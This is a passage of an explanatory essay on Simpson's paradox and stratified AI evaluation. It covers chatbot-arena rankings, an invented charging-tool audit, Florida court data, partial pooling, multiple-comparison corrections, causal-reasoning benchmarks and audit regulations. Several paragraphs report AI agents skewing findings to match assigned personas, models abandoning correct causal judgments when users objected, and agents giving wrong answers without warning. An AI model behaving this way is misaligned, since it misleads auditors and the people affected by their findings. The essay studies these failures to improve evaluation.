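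Some of its other evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers report that 72% of the votes cancel out, meaning that each is matched by another user's vote for the other model in the same pair. But 72% of the votes would also cancel out if every language group split 64% to 36% between the two models. The rankings for small groups are also unreliable, because a group could have as few as 50 votes, which gives each of the 52 models about two contests on average. Random groups of votes produced more uniform scores than language groups did, but this rules out chance only if the random groups were as small as the language groups.

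Moondra and colleagues also calculate that the top model on the Arena's website would beat the 50th only 53% of the time, based on a gap of 50 points. On the usual scale for such scores, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, the correct figure is 57%. That is still a small advantage for a model ranked 49 places higher, so a modest change in the mix of prompts could move a model many places in the ranking.

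Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the prompts by topic instead. About 30% concerned programming and software, so the overall ranking depends heavily on what software developers want. Rankings for some topics, such as home maintenance, had correlations above 0.93 with the overall ranking. The correlation was only 0.60 for data processing, where three Claude models were in the top five although none was in the top 20 overall. Minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses.

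Here too, new weights changed the order. This result does not independently confirm the language results, because both studies used the same public release of Arena votes from 2025. The votes also measure quality imperfectly within any topic. When one answer to a mathematical question was right and the other wrong, users chose the right one only 74% of the time.

### Averages that hide losses

An average score can give a misleading picture of a system even when the ranking is not in question. In *CogArena* (2026), which tests models on interactive experiments from behavioural research, gemini-3-flash-preview leads overall but comes last in the main comparison on one task. On another task, which involves risk, it leads the runner-up by 23.5 points.

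*The Flaw of Averages* proposes a measure called Harmony to show how well an average represents its parts. The researchers group a benchmark's questions by how similarly a model responds to them, then calculate:

pᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²)

Harmony = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

Here wᵢ is a group's share of the questions, aᵢ is the model's accuracy on that group, μ is its overall accuracy, k is the number of groups, and b reflects how much accuracy typically varies between groups. The values of p add up to 1. Harmony is 1 when all the values of p are equal and close to 0 when one group dominates.

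Harmony varied widely across 36 models and 19 benchmarks. Trimming over-represented questions hardly changed scores on BoolQ, a high-Harmony test of yes-or-no questions, but often changed them significantly on PubMedQA, a low-Harmony test of biomedical questions. These results show that averages can hide variation, but they don't show a change in which model ranks first.

A model can have high Harmony even when its scores differ widely between groups. Because b grows with the differences, a model that scores 10%, 50% and 90% on three groups of equal size has the same Harmony as one that scores 48%, 50% and 52%. The group scores are more informative.

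The losses in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* appeared after the researchers trained three small models to show less gender bias. They tested the models before and after on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Half the questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that there is no way to tell. The other half give enough information to answer. For one model, Mistral 7B, accuracy rose by an average of 26.4 points on the clear questions and 2.8 on the ambiguous ones, or 14.5 points overall. Part of that gain probably came from the model using the required answer format more often.

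On physical appearance, all three models did better on the clear questions after retraining but worse on the ambiguous ones, and the overall score didn't show the loss. A test with enough ambiguous questions would have ranked each original model above its retrained version on this topic. This can't be a Simpson reversal, because the models answered the same questions before and after retraining. The loss still matters for a study of bias, because a model that guesses on an ambiguous question has only a stereotype to go on.

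### The case for a single score

A company that has to choose one system for all its work needs to combine the results. In the example where A scores 90% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, and B scores 80% and 65%, a company whose questions are 80% easy should choose A if it cares only about the number of correct answers. A company given only the separate scores has to do that calculation itself. Jung and colleagues built a website that lets users choose the weights and recalculates the ranking.

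Overall scores are also more precise than scores for each stratum, because they use more data. A success rate of about 80% has a margin of error of roughly 6 points on the 148 hard tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, but 3 points on all 555 tasks. Separate scores also make it easier to pick a flattering result. Jung and colleagues divided the Arena's prompts into 53 categories, enough that an ordinary model may come first in one of them by luck. A single score with weights fixed in advance prevents a developer from choosing the category afterwards.

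The weights often make little difference to the decision. When *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared a general test in Korean with one designed for a guide to traditional Korean art, the same two models came first and second on both. The paper calls overall scores "vital for high-level progress tracking", despite its evidence that rankings depend on the mix. A single score works best for tracking progress, as long as the questions and weights stay the same from year to year.

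## How should an evaluation on a mixed population be designed and reported?

Suppose a prosecutor's office uses an AI tool that reads case files and recommends charges. An auditor examines 2,000 of its recommendations, half for Black defendants and half for white defendants. The tool recommended the gravest charge for 16% of the Black defendants and 25% of the white ones. The office could announce, with accurate figures, that its tool is easier on Black defendants. The full counts give a different picture:

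| Gravest charge recommended | Black defendants | White defendants | All defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| White victim | 80 of 200 (40%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |
| Black victim | 80 of 800 (10%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 90 of 1,000 (9%) |
| All cases | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 410 of 2,000 (20.5%) |

This is a complete Simpson reversal. Black defendants had the higher rate whether the victim was white or Black. Their overall rate was lower only because 80% of their cases had Black victims. Standardised to an even mix of white and Black victims, the rates are 25% for Black defendants and 17.5% for white defendants. The gap by victim's race, 32% against 9%, is larger than any gap by defendant's race.

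### From the counts to the report

The auditor could find the reversal only because the data included the victims' race. Most existing legal audits of language models vary only the defendant's attributes, but a charging decision also affects the victim, so an audit should record the victim's as well. An office that hides race from the tool still needs to keep it in a separate file for the auditor. Cases where the victim's race is unknown should have their own row, since dropping them could change the case mix.

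The auditor should choose the strata before seeing the tool's recommendations. After the Florida and Georgia studies, the victim's race is an obvious choice for a charging tool, and so is the kind of offence. The invented table ignores offences, so a real audit would have to repeat the comparison within each kind of offence.

Publishing all four cells lets readers apply their own case mix. The standardised rates are 34% for Black defendants and 25% for white defendants with the white defendants' mix of victims, and 16% and 10% with the Black defendants' mix. Black defendants have the higher rate under any mix, by 5 to 10 points, so the choice of reference matters much less here than it did in Florida's twelve-year data. The report should still name its reference population. An even mix suits this audit because it matches the 2,000 cases, but the 16% and 10% would be more useful for a county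 where 80% of victims are Black.

An evaluation should report the victim-race effect separately, because comparing defendants by race can't show it. If the developer retrained the tool to recommend the gravest charge in 32% of white-victim cases and 9% of Black-victim cases, regardless of the defendant's race, the standardised gap between defendants would fall to zero. The tool would still recommend that charge three and a half times as often when the victim was white.

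A short report of the original audit might read:

> The tool recommended the most serious charge in 32% of cases with white victims and 9% of cases with Black victims, a gap of 23 percentage points (95% interval: 20 to 26). When the victim was white, it recommended that charge for 40% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants. When the victim was Black, it did so for 10% of Black defendants and 5% of white defendants. Standardised to the mix of victims in all 2,000 cases, the rates were 25% for Black defendants and 17.5% for white defendants, a gap of 7.5 points (95% interval: 3 to 12). The overall rate was instead lower for Black defendants (16%) than for white defendants (25%), because 80% of each group's cases had victims of the defendant's own race. The auditor chose these comparisons before seeing the results and did not adjust for the seriousness of the offence.

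These counts describe what the tool did with the cases it received. They can't show whether it responded to the victim's race or to other facts correlated with race. To find out, the auditor would need a counterfactual audit, which could use the same 2,000 files with the races changed.

### Uncertainty in a real reversal

The intervals in the sample report come from a standard approximation. If one group has a rate p in n cases and another has a rate q in m cases, the 95% interval for the gap between them is:

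(p − q) ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m)

For the invented white-victim cases this gives 10 points plus or minus 7.5, so even 1,000 cases leave a wide range. Real data can be much weaker. Witmer (2015), in *How Much Do Minority Lives Matter?*, used 220 Florida cases in which people accused of assault, fatal or not, had relied on the state's Stand Your Ground self-defence law. The *Tampa Bay Times* had compiled the cases after a jury acquitted George Zimmerman of killing Trayvon Martin. Witmer combined Black and Hispanic people into one "minority" group. The intervals below are calculated from Witmer's counts:

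| Convictions | Minority defendants | White defendants | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White victim | 10 of 25 (40.0%) | 40 of 107 (37.4%) | +2.6 (−19 to +24) |
| Minority victim | 19 of 64 (29.7%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | +8.9 (−11 to +29) |
| All cases | 29 of 89 (32.6%) | 45 of 131 (34.4%) | −1.8 (−14 to +11) |

The reversal is complete, but zero is well inside all three intervals. One fewer conviction among the 25 minority defendants with white victims would have lowered their rate to 36%, below the white defendants' 37.4%, and made the reversal only partial. Two more convictions of minority defendants would have erased the overall difference that the subgroup differences reverse.

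The victim-race effect is larger. Courts convicted 37.9% of defendants with white victims and 27.3% of those with minority victims, a gap of 10.6 points with an interval from about −2 to +23. Witmer's logistic regression, which adjusts for the defendant's race, gives an odds ratio of 1.87 for a white victim, with an interval from about 0.9 to 3.8. These data alone are too weak to support Witmer's description of them as evidence that courts consider crimes against white people "much more serious". They point in the same direction as the much larger studies of death sentences, but they are also compatible with no effect, and they don't measure how strong each self-defence claim was.

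Witmer suggests asking students what would happen if every count were ten times larger. The percentages would stay the same, and so would the reversal, but the intervals would be much narrower. With 2,200 cases, the interval for the victim gap would run from about 7 to 15 points. The interval for the gap between defendants with minority victims would also exclude zero, but the interval for the 2.6-point gap in white-victim cases would still include it.

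An auditor who can choose which cases to examine can get more precise estimates from the same effort. If the auditor of the charging tool had drawn 500 cases from each of the four cells, the margin of error on the white-victim gap would have shrunk from 7.5 points to 5.9. The auditor would then need to reweight the overall rates to the office's real case mix, because the sample would no longer match it.

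### Partial pooling for sparse cells

Some cells will stay small whatever the auditor does. Merging them with others hides the differences that the audit is looking for, while reporting them alone gives rates that are mostly noise. *Partial pooling* is a compromise, in which each cell's estimate combines its own rate with a prediction based on the other cells:

estimate = γ × own rate + (1 − γ) × predicted rate, where γ = σ²/(σ² + d)

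Here d is the sampling variance of the cell's own rate, which is large when the cell has few cases, and σ² measures how much the true rates differ from the predictions.

Suppose a whole state adopts the charging tool. The predicted rate at which it recommends the gravest charge in white-victim cases is 30% in each county, and the true rates typically differ from that by about 5 points. One county has 20 such cases, and the tool recommended the gravest charge in nine of them (45%). Its γ is about 0.17, so its estimate is 32.5%. Another county also has a rate of 45%, but it has 800 cases, so its γ is 0.89 and its estimate is about 43%.

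*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) extends this method to evaluations where people can grade only a sample of the answers. An easily obtained prediction of the grade, such as a score from another language model, is available for every answer. *Prediction-powered smoothing* first averages the predictions over all the answers in a cell and corrects that average using the errors on the graded ones. The size of the correction depends on how well the predictions work, so a useless predictor barely worsens the estimate. The method then partially pools the corrected estimates. A charging audit that only counts recommendations would not need the predictions, but they could help if lawyers had to judge whether each recommendation was right.

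Kawano and colleagues tested the method on two fully graded datasets, so they could compare each estimate with the true value. The first contained phi-4's answers to 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types. Each trial used only 932 of the grades, about 27 per type. Estimating each type from its own grades gave a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Smoothing reduced the error to 6.1 points when the prediction for each question was the share of earlier models that had answered it correctly, and to 5.9 when it also used the grouping of types into five benchmarks. With weaker predictions, the errors were 7.0 to 7.5 points. Partial pooling without predictions barely helped, so most of the gain came from the predictions.

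In the second dataset, users rated 68,371 answers from 21 models in three kinds of conversation on a scale from 1 to 100. With only a tenth of the ratings, the method reduced the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5. In the quarter of cells with the least precise estimates, the average width of the 95% intervals fell from 15 points to 7. The best version of the method differed between the two datasets, so Kawano and colleagues devised a score for choosing among versions without knowing the true values.

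The method helps most in cells with very few cases, but there it is doubtful that the error in a cell's own estimate is normally distributed, as the method assumes. The method also assumes that the cells vary randomly around the predicted pattern. If the tool treats one small group unusually badly, smoothing will pull that group's figure towards the others and understate the problem. The regression that filled in a missing cell of the Florida table went wrong in a similar way. The cells in these tests were types of task and conversation, not groups of people, so the results don't show how often such an error would occur in a fairness audit. Reports should therefore show raw counts beside any smoothed rates.

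The method also requires a probability sample, in which every case has a known chance of selection. The researchers tested a sample in which answers that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be included. When they analysed it as if it were random, the bias persisted however many ratings they added. An audit of cases that defence lawyers had complained about would have the same problem.

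### False findings among many subgroups

Testing more strata also raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't there. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold and none of the differences is real, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. One simple protection is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons.

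In the charging audit, the gap between defendants with white victims has a p-value a little under 0.01. That is below the corrected threshold of 0.025 if the gap was one of two planned comparisons, but above the threshold of 0.0025 if the auditor found it after looking at 20 subgroups. Differences the auditor hadn't planned to test are still worth reporting, but only as leads.

In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked several language models whether Dutch data on research grants revealed a bias towards men. Success rates for men and women differed from one discipline to another, but no discipline showed significant evidence of bias after a correction for the number of disciplines. Women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive disciplines, so Simpson's paradox did not explain the overall difference. Every model answered incorrectly, either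 by treating the raw differences as bias or by invoking Simpson's paradox.

The choice of subgroups is only one of the analysis choices that can change a result. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but different personas, and the agents often reported opposing conclusions in line with their assigned beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had also analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human teams of different ideologies. Other AI systems passed 86% of the agents' reports on review, and a majority of human experts passed 78%. Reviewing the finished report therefore gives poor protection against an analyst who tried several methods and kept one.

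*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) proposes using AI agents to run every defensible analysis and report the whole range of results. In a pilot, letting the agents read the five top-rated reports made their answers much more alike. This agreement is weak evidence that the answers were right, since the agents may just have copied the same choices. For the charging tool, an auditor might combine three ways to classify offences, two ways to handle unknown races and four reference mixes. The auditor could then report the gap under all 24 combinations and mark the one planned in advance as the main result.

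### Can a language model do the analysis?

Evaluators increasingly hand data analysis to language models, so it matters whether the models detect a reversal. Du and colleagues built the CausalPitfalls benchmark to test this and related skills. Its Simpson tasks resemble Pearl's drug example, with age in place of sex. The easiest questions name age as the confounder and ask about Simpson's paradox directly. The hardest ask only whether the drug affects recovery. For full marks, a model must identify the confounder, report the effect within each group and flag the overall figure as misleading.

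On the benchmark's combined score for Simpson's paradox and selection bias, the best of ten models, o4-mini, scored 41% when it read the raw data and 62% when it wrote code to analyse them. GPT-4.1 rose from 17% to 47%. Hints mattered at least as much as code. Across all 15 kinds of task, o4-mini's score with code fell from 57% on the easiest questions to 33% on the hardest. Such a model can help a person who already suspects a reversal, but it may not point one out to someone who doesn't.

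In a separate test, the researchers changed the name of a drink from "HealthPlus" to "UltraSugar" without changing the data. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled the drink healthy or harmful according to its name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled it healthy every time, even when the data showed harm. A model with strong priors about race and crime could misread an audit in the same way.

Those models are all old now, and newer ones do much better on related tests. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 correctly answered 81% of questions about adjusting for a confounder, compared with 41% for GPT-3.5, although there were only 74 such questions. GPT-5.2 scored only 51% on questions about colliders, where adjusting is a mistake. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (2026) found that the rate at which models correctly described charts with surprising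 patterns rose from 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 73% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is probably the most demanding of the newer tests. It gives an agent a story, a dataset and a causal question, such as which variables the analyst must not adjust for. Some questions can't be answered from the data, and the agent should decline to answer them. On tasks with a definite right response, GPT-6 Astra passed 96% in the realistic exam and 90% in a harder one, while GPT-5.5 passed 81% and 69%. Every model could work out from the story which variables affected which, so the differences between models arose later in the analysis.

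Leban and colleagues found two weaknesses that matter for audits done by models. The models' 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, usually because they were too narrow. Even models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. Such an audit might therefore present a result like Witmer's as more certain than it is, or report an effect of race that the data can't isolate.

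An agent can also get a good result despite poor reasoning. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 30 agents designed drones after seeing records of only the drones that had survived. Some versions of the task included a Simpson's paradox. In the best agent's final designs, 68% of the drones survived, compared with 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. But only 5% to 7% of all sessions earned any credit for explaining the causes, so the agents found many of their adequate designs by trial and error. The best agent used Claude Opus 4.5, which is several versions behind the current Claude models.

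None of the newer tests scores Simpson reversals separately, so nobody has shown how reliably current models notice one without a hint. They probably notice them much more often than the models of 2025 did. Even so, *Fail Loudly* (2026) found that an agent built for data analysis gave plausible but wrong answers, with no warning, on 405 of 1,054 tasks. A system with automatic checks at each step reduced this to 289. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* found that models that had correctly rejected a causal claim often changed their answer when the user objected, so an auditor should avoid telling the model which result to expect.

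As a safeguard, *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026) tests AI-written analysis code on artificial data with a known structure before applying it to real data. The charging-tool table would serve as such a test. Model-written code that returns only 16% and 25% for this table isn't ready for the real cases.

Another safeguard is to do the calculations in ordinary software and have the model only describe the results. Komarla (2026), in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?*, does this for prisoners who want to challenge their sentences under California's Racial Justice Act. Human graders gave 30 reports by GPT-5-mini an average of 0.80 out of 1 for explaining confidence intervals, but 0.61 for explaining the limits of the sample size. The prompt also includes an instruction to attribute disparities to systemic factors,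 which assumes a cause before anyone has examined it. The basic calculation compares white and non-white prisoners, so applying it to the charging tool without a breakdown by victim race would produce the misleading headline.

### What the rules require

As adopted in 2024, Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to describe, where appropriate, how well a system performs for particular groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. High-risk uses include several in law enforcement and the courts. The article does not specify which strata to use, nor does it require cell counts or case mixes. It is also unclear whether a charging tool is "used on" victims, so a provider might comply by reporting figures for defendants alone.

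These duties do not yet apply to most such systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed the main deadline for the Act's listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act will not fully take effect until 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly bought itself time.

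New York City's 2023 rules for automated hiring tools are more specific. They require a yearly audit and publication of the number of applicants and the selection rate by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. But they don't require a breakdown by kind of job, so the published rates could mislead in the same way as Berkeley's overall admission rates.

California's Racial Justice Act requires a comparison among similar cases, but Komarla notes that it doesn't specify which differences to control for. Courts have had little chance to settle this. A state committee found only three cases in which a trial court had ruled on the merits of a statistical claim after a full hearing. In two of them, the court rejected the expert's method and faulted the defence for not giving examples of people whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct. An auditor who expects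 to defend a finding in court should therefore keep the plan that fixed the strata, and report pairs of similar cases in which the tool recommended different charges alongside the four-cell table.
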